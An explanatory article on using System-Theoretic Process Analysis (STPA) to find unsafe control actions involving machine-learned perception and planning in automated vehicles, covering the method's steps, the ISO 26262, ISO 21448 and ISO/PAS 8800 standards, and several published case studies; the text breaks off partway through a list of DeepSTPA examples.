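# STPA unsafe control action analysis for machine-learning components in autonomous vehicles

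## How STPA finds unsafe control actions, and which vehicle safety standards it serves

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm and what its design must rule out, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method in the 2000s, and the usual guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In March 2025, SAE International published a formal standard, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307), which sets out the terms, the steps and the documents that an analysis must produce. In *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), Vernacchia, who chairs the SAE task force on STPA, credits the text to practitioners from more than 47 companies, in fields from aerospace and cars to medicine and software.

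### Accidents in which nothing fails

STPA starts from the observation that an accident can happen while every part of a system works as specified. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose legs, sensors and software all met their specifications. The software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs. But the legs also shook when they unfolded during the descent, and the shaking produced the same signal. Engineers knew about this noise, but nobody put it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. Its developers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. According to Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), the lander struck Mars at about 80 kilometres an hour.

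Older methods look for failures. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts from an accident and traces back the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer supposes that each component fails in turn and follows the consequences. Both work well for valves and relays, which break at rates that engineers can estimate, but software does not wear out. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that most software-related losses come from errors in the requirements. In these cases the program behaves as its developers intended, but that behaviour is unsafe in the system around it. She therefore treats safety as a control problem, with component failure as one of several reasons why a system might lose control.

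It is less certain how much more STPA finds in practice than older methods do. Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every comparison so far, STPA had found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They supported this with presentations from MIT's own STPA workshops. In 2026, Leveson said that scientific comparisons with the older methods were just beginning.

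### Step one: losses and hazards

The Handbook divides STPA into four steps, and J3307 keeps them. Adaptive cruise control can illustrate these steps. It holds the driver's chosen speed and brakes when the car gets too close to a vehicle ahead. A conventional version uses radar and hand-written rules, with no machine learning.

The analyst first lists the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system will not accept. For a car, Leveson and Thomas give two: death or serious injury, and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it. Next come the hazards. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. Their list for cars has four:

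- H1: the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from nearby objects
- H2: the vehicle enters a dangerous area
- H3: the vehicle exceeds the speed or forces that are safe in its surroundings
- H4: the vehicle exposes its occupants to harm, such as fire or a closing door

The Handbook sets three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state of the system, not a faulty component or a condition of the environment. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state that the designers want to prevent. An aircraft in flight can crash, for example, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are meant to fly. Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving out the word "unsafe", since the hazards should define what unsafe means.

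"Brake failure" is not a hazard under the first criterion, although many engineers would list it first. An analyst who starts from brake failure will look for ways the brakes can fail, and will miss the case where a car with working brakes hits the vehicle ahead because no controller commanded braking. H1 covers both cases and leaves their causes to later steps. It also describes a condition designers can influence, since they can affect how much room their own car leaves even though they cannot stop other drivers from braking hard.

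Analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. H1 becomes "the vehicle must keep a safe distance from nearby objects". A second kind of constraint applies once the hazard has occurred. If the gap becomes too small, for example, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies a device. Leveson and Thomas warn that choosing a solution this early tends to hide better ones.

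### Step two: the control structure

The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, run downwards, and feedback runs upwards. In the example, the driver is at the top, and switches the system on and sets a speed. The cruise controller is below the driver and sends acceleration and braking requests to the engine and brakes, which act on the moving car. Wheel-speed sensors and the radar send information back up. The diagram shows functions, not wiring, and an arrow means only that a command can be sent. The analyst considers in step four whether the command arrives and is carried out.

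Each controller has a control algorithm, which determines its control actions, and a process model, which represents the controlled process and its surroundings. Here, the process model includes the car's speed, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and how fast the gap is closing. Analysts can use the process model to work out what feedback the controller needs. For example, a controller responsible for keeping a distance needs that distance in its process model, so a sensor has to supply it. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as a controller that can apply the brakes but receives no feedback for determining when to apply them.

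### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard under worst-case conditions when it is given or withheld in a stated context. The analyst considers four ways each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. The table applies them to the cruise controller's braking request. The entries are illustrative, and X stands for a number the engineers would have to supply.

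| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The cruise controller does not provide a braking request while the car is closing on a slower vehicle inside the safe distance [H1] | It must provide a braking request in that situation |
| Provided | The cruise controller provides a braking request while the road ahead is clear and another vehicle follows closely [H1] | It must not provide a braking request in that situation |
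| Too early, too late or out of order | The cruise controller provides a braking request more than X seconds after a slower vehicle cuts in [H1] | It must provide the request within X seconds of the cut-in |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The cruise controller stops the braking request before the car has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead [H1] | It must continue the request until the speeds match |

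A well-formed UCA has five parts. In the second row, the source is the cruise controller, the type is "provides", the control action is the braking request, the context is the clear road with a close follower, and the link is to hazard H1. The context largely determines whether braking is unsafe. Designers would not have included a braking request that was always unsafe.

Leveson and Thomas identify two mistakes in writing a UCA's context. The first is to state the outcome instead of the context, as in "provides a braking request, resulting in a collision", which gives the engineer no situation from which to derive a requirement. The second is to state the controller's belief, as in "provides a braking request when it wrongly takes a bridge for a vehicle". The context must describe the true state of the world, because a false belief is a cause of the UCA, and STPA identifies causes in step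 four.

The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. In the Handbook's table for Auto-Hold, a function that keeps a stopped car from rolling after the driver releases the brake pedal, the column for this type is "N/A" throughout because Hold and Release are single commands. Commands with a magnitude or a direction need extra care under the second type, since a controller can brake at the right moment but too weakly or too hard.

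Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but an analyst can still miss contexts in which a braking request could be dangerous. Identifying those contexts is the hard part of the analysis for a car on public roads.

An unsafe control action (UCA) stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. A driver can usually override a cruise control that fails to brake, but the analyst still records the failure because the driver might be looking elsewhere and no one would deliberately design the controller to behave that way. STPA analyzes the worst case and does not estimate how likely a UCA is.

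### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action (UCA) could occur, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas list four types of cause for a UCA: a physical failure of the controller, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe command from another controller, and a process model that does not match reality.

Their example of the last is an aircraft's automatic brake as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing. The anti-skid function briefly releases and reapplies the brakes, and the wheel-speed signal momentarily reads zero. The brake controller registers the aircraft as stopped, so it does not brake. A cruise control could go wrong in a similar way on a bend, where the radar beam no longer points at the vehicle ahead. The process model would then show an empty lane, and the controller would accelerate towards the set speed.

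In the other kind of scenario, the controller correctly sends the braking request, but the car does not slow down, because a wire is broken, another controller has overridden the request, or the road is icy.

Each scenario leads to another, more concrete requirement, for example that the cruise controller must not accelerate for some seconds after losing track of a vehicle on a bend. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing factors on their own, such as "radar failure". Such a list repeats FMEA and leaves out combinations of factors.

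Step four has been the least structured of STPA's four steps, and it is the one that has changed since the Handbook. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes before looking for detailed causes. The first two classes distinguish unsafe commands that the controller gave despite correct information about the context from those it gave with inadequate information. Thomas lists trials going back to 2016 and reports that each found scenarios that earlier analyses had missed. The newer method has more rules and requires longer training.

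### Sense, plan and act

An automated vehicle contains the same kind of loop on a larger scale, which engineers commonly divide into sense, plan and act parts. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) describes this division for a fully automated car at the German supplier Continental. The sense part combines data from cameras, radars, lidar (laser ranging) and wheel-speed sensors into a model of the surroundings. In the plan part, a driving strategy picks the next manoeuvre, a trajectory planner turns it into a path with positions and speeds over time, and a motion controller converts the path into torque requests. The act part consists of the brakes, steering and engine control.

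Learned components, usually neural networks, are used mainly for sensing and planning. In sensing, networks trained on labelled recordings detect vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings. In planning, learned models predict what other road users will do, and some also choose the trajectory. An end-to-end model does both sensing and planning, and is trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a trajectory or vehicle commands. The act part usually remains conventional. In the control loop, a perception network supplies the content of the process model, and a learned planner replaces the control algorithm. In an end-to-end model, the boundary between the process model and the control algorithm may not be visible.

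### The two road-vehicle standards

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its process begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the driving situation occurs) and controllability (how easily someone could still prevent the harm). These ratings, which have no counterpart in STPA, together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, the most demanding; events below that scale need only ordinary quality management. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rate a loss of steering on a highway as having the highest severity, medium exposure and no controllability, since a fully automated car has no driver to take over. The result is ASIL C.

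ISO 21448 covers risks that arise without a malfunction, which ISO 26262 leaves out. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance. A triggering condition is anything in the driving scenario that exposes such an insufficiency. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes.

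ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover different hazards because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. Its examples of an insufficient specification include an adaptive cruise control with an incompletely specified headway distance. The car follows too closely, so H1 occurs even though no component has failed. ISO 21448 also covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. A pedestrian detector that overlooks a person in an unusual posture has not broken down, so its error falls under this standard. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), the companion to J3307 on carrying out an analysis, includes an appendix on using STPA for SOTIF.

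## The Continental studies and the use of STPA in SOTIF analysis

In 2017, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues from the University of Stuttgart and Continental tried STPA within an ISO 26262 process on Continental's design for a fully automated car. The car would drive without any human input, which is Level 5 on SAE International's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation.

### STPA and HARA on a driverless car

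To combine HARA's risk ratings with STPA's wider search for hazards, the team alternated between the two. The engineers began with STPA's lists of accidents (the older word for losses) and hazards, and with its control structure diagram, which helped them define the "item", ISO 26262's term for the system under assessment. They used both lists in the HARA, where they placed hazards in driving situations, rated them and wrote safety goals. They then used the situations in STPA as contexts for unsafe control actions and as variables for the process model. One variable was road type, with values such as highway, city, mountain and intersection. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues had found no guidance in STPA on how to choose these variables.

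The analysis produced 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 scenarios. One chain runs as follows:

- Accident: the car hits an object moving ahead of it on a highway.
- Hazard: the car loses steering control because it received a wrong value for longitudinal torque.
- Safety goal from the HARA: the car must not lose steering control on a highway (ASIL C).
- Control action: the "function platform", the computer that drives the car, sends a trajectory to the motion controller. The trajectory is a series of points in time, each with a position, speed, acceleration, heading and curvature.
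- Unsafe control action: the platform does not provide a valid trajectory to the motion controller while driving too fast on a highway.
- Constraint: the platform must always provide a valid trajectory to the motion controller while driving on a highway.
- Scenario: the platform receives wrong signals from the backend, a remote server, because the connection is poor.
- Further constraint: the platform must receive correct backend data without delay.

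The unsafe control action, hazard and constraint are only loosely linked. The unsafe control action is a missing trajectory, but the hazard concerns a wrong torque value. The constraint drops the condition "too fast" without explanation. "Valid" is also undefined, though an engineer would need a definition of a valid trajectory to build a planner.

A larger problem is that the hazard list includes causes, which belong in step four under the criteria in the Handbook, published a year later. The paper prints four of the 176 hazards, and all four describe a fault or missing information inside the car, such as wrong data in the environmental model or a failure to detect a moving obstacle. Including causes probably explains why the list is so much longer than Leveson and Thomas advise.

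The study offers little for learned components. It treats the function platform as one box that turns sensor feedback into a trajectory, and does not analyse learning. A network that overlooks a lorry and a planner that misjudges a gap could both lead to the same bad trajectory, but the diagram does not distinguish between these causes. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues did show that STPA and HARA can exchange results in an industrial project. They also called STPA effective and efficient, but they did not compare its effort or results with those of another method.

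### Lane changes and safety in use

In *Missing no Interaction*, Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) applied STPA to Cruising Chauffeur, a system Continental was developing to drive on highways, potentially for long periods before handing control back to the driver. They wanted to know whether STPA could support "safety in use", the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards not caused by a malfunction. To limit the effort, they analysed only the lane-change function, in two traffic situations.

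They identified 12 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, and derived 41 requirements. In one unsafe control action, the system requests a lane change when there is no gap in the target lane. They attribute this to an incorrect process model, in which the system registers a gap that does not exist. A perception network could produce this error, although the study does not explain how.

A safety expert had also drawn up requirements by brainstorming. Six of them mainly concerned lane changing, and the team could match three of these to STPA results. The unmatched requirements included watching for motorcycles overtaking between the lanes and not making automated lane changes while the system is handing control back to the driver.

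Even the matches were sometimes loose. The expert required that the car not block the corridor that drivers form for emergency vehicles. The matching STPA requirement forbids a lane change request when traffic or road conditions do not allow one. A developer could implement the STPA requirement without considering emergency vehicles, and Abdulkhaleq and colleagues warned of this risk themselves.

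STPA also identified requirements that the expert had not listed. One was that the system must not lose track of other road users during the lane change, which could happen if the car's sideways or turning motion disturbs the sensors. Another was that lane markings must be visible and of good quality, which a carmaker cannot guarantee. The team discussed this and arrived at a usable requirement that the car must not change lanes while it cannot detect the marking it would cross, because the line might be solid. Many of the other requirements concerned malfunctions or ordinary driving functions, so someone with experience had to sort them.

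The STPA analysis missed the motorcycles because STPA does not generate traffic situations and the analysts had worked with only two, whereas the expert had typically pictured a new one for each requirement. The team therefore proposed analysing more traffic situations, either at the start of STPA or during the search for causes. The comparison covers only six requirements, one function and one expert, so it is too small to give a rate of missed hazards, but it shows that each method can miss requirements that the other finds.

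Safety in use overlaps heavily with SOTIF. In earlier work presented at a 2016 workshop, Abdulkhaleq and others treated functional safety, SOTIF and safety in use as separate categories, but ISO 21448 now covers most of safety in use. The standard includes foreseeable misuse, which it divides into direct and indirect. Direct misuse, such as switching on a highway function in a city, can trigger hazardous behaviour. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising the car, cannot trigger it but leaves nobody to correct it. ISO 21448 would now cover both the overlooked motorcycle and the drowsy driver.

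### Matching the SOTIF chain to STPA

ISO 21448 explains harm without malfunction as a causal chain. The chain starts when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, the standard's term for an insufficiency of specification or performance. In a single element, such as a camera's detection software, the result is an "output insufficiency". This contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, alone or together with output insufficiencies of other elements, and the behaviour creates the hazard. Harm follows if someone in the scenario can be hurt and nobody gains control of the situation in time.

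In *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues match the chain to STPA term by term, using the example of a car that pulls up at a bus stop in winter.

| ISO 21448 | Bus-stop example | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The designers did not provide for covered kerbs | Causal factor in a loss scenario |
| Triggering condition | Snow covers the kerb | Causal factor in a loss scenario |
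| Hazardous behaviour | The car leaves its lane and drives over the kerb | Unsafe control action |
| Hazard | The car comes too close to a pedestrian | Hazard |
| Scenario condition | Someone is waiting at the stop | Context of the unsafe control action |
| Harm | The collision injures the person | Loss |

The last row is only a partial match, because harm in ISO 21448 covers physical injury but not damage to property.

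The third row is disputed. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, point out that ISO 21448 never defines hazardous behaviour. They define it as a concrete vehicle action that an outside observer could see as movement. An unsafe control action is an error at the interface between one controller and another controller or an actuator, so they do not accept the two terms as synonyms. For example, if a planner sends a dangerous trajectory and a downstream safety function blocks it, an unsafe control action has occurred but hazardous behaviour has not. For a controller deep inside the system, ISO's "output insufficiency" seems the closer match.

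Two cases show how the terms work together. In the first, the emergency braking system's perception component, which may be machine-learned, mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. The unsafe control action is a braking request while the road ahead is clear and another vehicle follows closely. The insufficiency is the misclassification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. ISO does not specify that circumstance. An engineer might suspect low sun, or a sign on the outside of a bend. If the component used hand-written rules, the engineer could read the code to see which circumstances would cause the error, but a neural network has no such rules, so the engineer has to rely largely on testing.

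*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) describes the second case, in which perception works but the plan is wrong. A system that keeps a car in its lane may follow the vehicle ahead when it finds no lane markings. If the driver ahead swerves, the system steers the car away from the lane centre, which is the unsafe control action. The swerving is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is in the strategy of following the vehicle ahead. Becker and colleagues suggest checking that vehicle's path against landmarks beside the road. Engineers chose the strategy in their system, but a planner trained on recordings of human drivers could learn a similar strategy without anyone specifying it, leaving no written rule for the analyst to question.

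### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448 does not require STPA, and using STPA does not by itself satisfy the standard. Clause 7 calls for a systematic search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and Graubohm and colleagues describe STPA as one of many methods the standard offers for this search. The worked STPA example is in Annex B, which ISO marks as informative, meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The bibliography of the 2022 edition lists the Handbook and the 2017 Continental study.

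Graubohm and colleagues also criticize the annex's example for going straight from unsafe control actions to lists of causal factors, leaving out the loss scenarios. They argue that this could limit the search to conditions that engineers already know cause problems. In their own analysis of a driverless vehicle, they wrote out the scenarios and added a fifth step to derive triggering conditions from them.

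Their trial also showed that the analysis depends on the analyst identifying every behaviour that could cause a hazard. They started from one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and named two behaviours that could cause it: not braking to a standstill, and leaving the lane towards the pedestrian. If the analyst forgets a behaviour at this point, the analysis also misses its unsafe control actions and scenarios. Motorcycles were missed in much the same way in 2018. Ahlbrecht and colleagues see the same gap, and propose specifying the intended behaviour and the operating conditions systematically before STPA begins.

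### A highway chauffeur, analysed on paper

Becker and colleagues at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center tried to fill that gap with crash data. They studied a generic Level 3 "highway chauffeur", which drives on highways but needs a driver ready to take over when asked. They followed the 2019 predecessor of ISO 21448, although it formally covered only Levels 1 and 2.

To find contexts, the analysts broke each control action's surroundings into variables. For a lane change at constant speed, the target lane could be clear or have an object alongside, slightly ahead or slightly behind, and the current lane could be clear or have a vehicle ahead. They checked each of the eight combinations against six guidewords, an expanded version of STPA's four types, which made 48 cases for a single control action. They then used a logic-minimisation algorithm to merge cases whose differences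 did not matter. One resulting unsafe control action was changing lanes too late when there is a vehicle ahead. Its possible causes included a delay in updating the map of free space and a film of water on the radar.

Becker and colleagues compiled 210 scenario variables to help identify causes, drawing partly on the categories in the US database of fatal crashes. The variables include crosswinds, swerving trailers, pedestrians in dark clothing and motorcycles. Becker and colleagues present the list as an aid to brainstorming, not a checklist, and an analyst would still have to imagine a motorcycle riding between the lanes.

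The study arrived at four hazards:

- leaving the lane or the road
- changing into an occupied lane
- stopping partway through a lane change
- interfering with a more important safety system

It listed 81 triggering events, 59 from system limitations and 22 from foreseeable misuse, and 126 possible countermeasures. Becker and colleagues also found that one set of unsafe control actions could serve both standards. Causes involving electrical or electronic failures go to the ISO 26262 analysis, and system limitations and misuse go to the SOTIF analysis. This division gives some order to the sorting that had taken the Continental team effort.

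Becker and colleagues analyzed a system without a detailed design and ran no simulations or road tests. The 81 events are therefore candidates, and the study gives no evidence of how often they occur or whether the countermeasures work. The limitations include some related to learned components, such as incomplete training data, but the study examines no actual network. Becker and colleagues thought it unlikely that any analysis would capture every triggering event.

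### AI components without an integrity level

Sorting causes between two standards works only if someone carries out both analyses. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that developers sometimes skip the second analysis. They are concerned with components that the HARA rates as quality management (QM) and that developers then assume are irrelevant to safety.

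Their example is a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways but requires them to keep supervising the car. A perception network helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. In the scenario, the car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, and the network wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and an incorrect trajectory takes the car out of its lane and into another vehicle.

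Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event at severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2. ISO 26262 classifies that combination as QM, partly because the situation is rare; an exposure rating of 3 would have made it ASIL A. Under ISO 21448, the developer must assess the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation. This event therefore still needs assessment under ISO 21448, although ISO 26262 screens it out.

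The argument about the two screens is sound. It also holds for components that don't use AI, but it is more pressing for AI because perception networks can err without breaking down. The example does not establish how large the risk is; Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion that it exceeds the acceptable level. They trace its causes with a cause tree and mention STPA only as one of several suitable methods.

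Once SOTIF analysis has found such a hazard, they turn to ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles that supplements the other two standards. It applies when an AI model's behaviour contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, the specification sets out a life cycle for the AI system, from safety requirements through data and testing to monitoring on the road. Developers must reapprove a modified AI system before it returns to service. They must also be able to trace each AI safety requirement to dataset requirements, and back.

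The hands-off example shows how this turns a general constraint into measurable ones. The starting point is a requirement that the vehicle use diverse sensors to make sure it is inside its permitted area. From this Abbaspour and colleagues derive, among others, these requirements for the perception module:

- It must classify the car's location correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
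- Its accuracy must not vary by more than two percentage points between urban, suburban and rural areas.
- It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow the car within 100 milliseconds.

The numbers are a proof of concept and need work. At five classifications a second, an error rate of one per cent would mean 180 errors an hour, so the two limits in the first requirement cannot both describe the same count. STPA's process model also makes it easy to see a weakness in the confidence threshold. The threshold guards against low-confidence classifications, but a network that wrongly placed the car on the motorway with a score of 0.95 would pass. Abbaspour and colleagues would test the module across many scenarios and tighten the thresholds if the measured risk came out too high. This would help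 only if the scenarios included roads that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

STPA does not link safety constraints to data. An STPA constraint can require a car to detect motorcycles between lanes before it changes lane. For a learned detector, the tracing that ISO/PAS 8800 demands would turn that constraint into a requirement on the dataset, which would need enough recordings of motorcycles between lanes for training and separate ones for testing.

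## Writing unsafe control actions when a learned component perceives, plans or drives

Analysts have to know which controller gives the dangerous command before they can turn a safety constraint into a requirement on training data. With a learned component, this depends on where the component sits in the control loop. A perception network informs a planner, a learned planner gives commands, and an end-to-end model turns sensor input into commands with no separate planner to examine.

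### Three places for a learned component

When a network only perceives, the planner is the source of the unsafe control action (UCA), and the network's error belongs in a loss scenario. Molloy and McDermid (2022) explain in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the planner cannot catch the error because it has no other source to check the perceived "world model" against, so it has to treat the model as true. A correct planning algorithm can then steer the car into an object that perception missed.

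The *STPA Handbook* gives four reasons why a process model can be wrong: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misinterprets correct feedback, the feedback arrives late or never, or the design does not provide it. Acar Celik and colleagues analysed a learned perception component in 2022. According to Zimmermann's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems* (2022), they considered two of the four reasons especially relevant to neural networks: incorrect feedback and feedback that is missing when the controller needs it.

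The analyst also has to decide whether the network is part of the controller. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) ends the analysis of a controller's own behaviour at the controller's boundary and examines the sources of its input separately. Suppose a camera image clearly shows a pedestrian, but the network leaves the pedestrian out of its list of objects. If the diagram places the network outside the planner, the planner received inadequate input. If the diagram places both in one box, the controller misread a correct image. Either diagram works, but an analyst who switches between them may record the same scenario twice or miss it.

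A learned planner issues the UCA itself. Its control action is usually a trajectory, as in the Continental design that Abdulkhaleq and colleagues analysed. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, divide a highway pilot into strategic, tactical and operational controllers. The operational controller only has to follow the trajectory closely. The tactical controller above it is responsible for whether the trajectory is safe, so the analyst should look for the UCA there.

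A trajectory can be on time and still be wrong, so a UCA needs a precise context. Yang and colleagues list one UCA as too much or too little control "during unplanned situations while driving". An engineer could not derive a test from that, because it specifies no particular road state.

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides end-to-end models into modular and monolithic ones. A modular model keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate modules but trains them together, so engineers can still examine what passes between them. A monolithic model is a single network that turns sensor input into actuator commands. The analyst can write UCAs for both kinds in the usual way, because a UCA describes only the command and the situation on the road.

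A monolithic model causes difficulty in step four because it has no explicit process model. The analyst cannot look up whether the model failed to detect the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and still braked too late. The analyst can still ask whether the camera image showed the pedestrian adequately. If it did, finding the cause takes experiments on the model, such as replaying the scene with the pedestrian in brighter clothing.

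### A braking request that comes too late

An illustrative calculation shows how to write the UCA. A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². Full braking begins 0.5 seconds after the planner requests it. The car covers 7.5 m during this delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 26.25 m to stop.

The perception network first detects a pedestrian in the car's path at 40 m. To avoid false alarms, the software waits for repeated detections and confirms the pedestrian one second later, at 25 m. The planner requests braking immediately, and the brakes take hold at 17.5 m. Slowing from 15 m/s at 6 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 17.5), or about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h).

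- **UCA:** The planner provides the braking request too late, when a pedestrian in the car's path is less than 26.25 m away and the car is travelling at 15 m/s [H1].
- **Constraint:** At 15 m/s, the planner must provide the braking request before the distance to a pedestrian in the car's path falls below 26.25 m.

An analyst focused on the network might instead write that the planner "does not provide the braking request when the network has confirmed a pedestrian". The corresponding constraint would be that the planner must request braking when the network confirms a pedestrian. The car in the example meets that constraint and still hits the pedestrian, because the confirmation comes too late. This version misses the delay because its context describes the network's output instead of the road.

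Several loss scenarios could explain the collision or one like it:

- **Late feedback:** The pedestrian wears dark clothing, and the network detects them in some camera frames but not in others. The process model shows a clear road until the distance is 25 m.
- **Incorrect feedback:** The network classifies the pedestrian as a fixed object at the kerb, so the planner expects the object to stay out of the lane. Molloy and McDermid note that wrong predictions of this kind were a factor in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.
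- **Correct feedback, late plan:** The planner receives the pedestrian's position at 40 m but delays braking, because drivers in its training recordings often braked late.
- **Timely request, weak braking:** The planner requests braking at 26.25 m, but the road is wet and the car brakes at only 4 m/s². It hits the pedestrian at about 8.7 m/s, although the planner met its constraint.

Engineers can also use the calculation to compare remedies. The planner has to send its request within 0.92 seconds of the first detection, so the one-second confirmation is less than a tenth of a second too slow. Engineers could require faster confirmation or lower the car's speed slightly, since at 14.6 m/s it would stop just short of the pedestrian with the same wait. The planner could also request gentle braking, at 2 m/s², at the first detection. If this request also has a 0.5-second delay, the car slows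 to 13 m/s before full braking begins and stops with about 4.4 m to spare.

Faster confirmation and early gentle braking will both make the car brake more often for objects that do not exist, which is also a UCA when another vehicle follows closely. The engineers have to weigh this unnecessary braking against braking too late, and they would miss the trade-off if they wrote a constraint only for the perception network.

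### Applying the four types to feedback

Some analysts apply the four UCA types to information as well as to commands. Thomas does this in step four to find out how a process model could become wrong. The controller might not update it, update it incorrectly, update it too early or too late, or stop updating it too soon or continue too long. The same types can be applied to the output of a perception network:

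| Type | Feedback to the planner | Possible unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The object list omits a pedestrian who is crossing | The planner does not request braking |
| Provided | The object list includes a pedestrian while the road is clear | The planner requests braking with a vehicle close behind |
| Too late | The software confirms the pedestrian at 25 m | The planner requests braking too late |
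| Stopped too soon | The software drops the pedestrian when a van briefly hides them | The planner stops braking too soon |

The types are useful because they prompt the analyst to consider timing. An engineer who thinks only of missed objects and false alarms could easily overlook the pedestrian behind the van.

The drawback of treating feedback as a control action is that feedback is not a command. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) includes the driver's processing of feedback in its table of control actions and gives "ignore" as one way it can go wrong. Whether ignoring the feedback is dangerous depends on what the driver then does, which is a separate control action. An analyst who lists late feedback and late braking as two UCAs counts both a cause and its effect, which makes the total misleading.

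Thomas avoids this by using the types only to look for causes. Molloy and McDermid make a similar separation using HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a different method in which guidewords prompt analysts to consider deviations from the intended design. They adapt it to perception and assume that a vehicle-level analysis has already identified the hazards.

### Openpilot

Zimmermann applied STPA to Openpilot, Comma AI's open-source Level 2 driver assistance software. One of its neural networks uses camera images to predict where the car should drive. Another estimates from the driver's head position and eyes whether the driver is paying attention.

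The analysis covers the planner's outputs and commands to brake, accelerate, steer and alert the driver, and it lists 19 loss scenarios. Seven are hardware failures, such as a broken cable. Six concern alerts to the driver, and six concern acceleration or steering plans that are missing, late or cut short. None describes a cause that could make a network misread the road or the driver's face. The planner's UCAs also omit a plan that arrives on time but is wrong for the road, an obvious error to expect from a learned planner.

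Zimmermann concluded in a thesis that STPA finds obvious, generic weaknesses of neural networks but is unsuited to finding errors inside them. Zimmermann's reasons are that the errors depend on how developers trained the network, that there are too many possible scenarios to cover, and that without data on the network's accuracy, analysts cannot estimate how often a scenario will occur.

In a simulation study that Zimmermann also discusses, Norden and colleagues (2020) found the kind of scenario that the STPA lacked. They ran a modified version of Openpilot, without its radar and driver monitoring, in a driving simulator and found roughly one dangerous situation in 10,000 runs of ten seconds each. In some runs, sun glare shifted the estimated position of the vehicle ahead, and the planner could keep accelerating. An analyst who knew about cameras could have written this scenario in an STPA,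 so the gap is partly due to how far Zimmermann took step four. But only testing could have shown how often dangerous situations occurred.

### Adding training and network layers

Zimmermann's control structure does not include Openpilot's developers or its training data, and most analyses of other systems also omit developers and training data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers selected from 144 search results. All 31 modelled the system in operation, but only two also modelled its development. None modelled the parts within a component.

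Their extension, DeepSTPA, does both. It adds the steps of development to the control structure and divides the network into layers. They tried it on an automatic emergency brake controlled by a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each possible action. They give five examples of UCAs:

- UCA-1: The reward function is incomplete.
- UCA-2: Developers choose the wrong hyperparameters, the settings that govern training.
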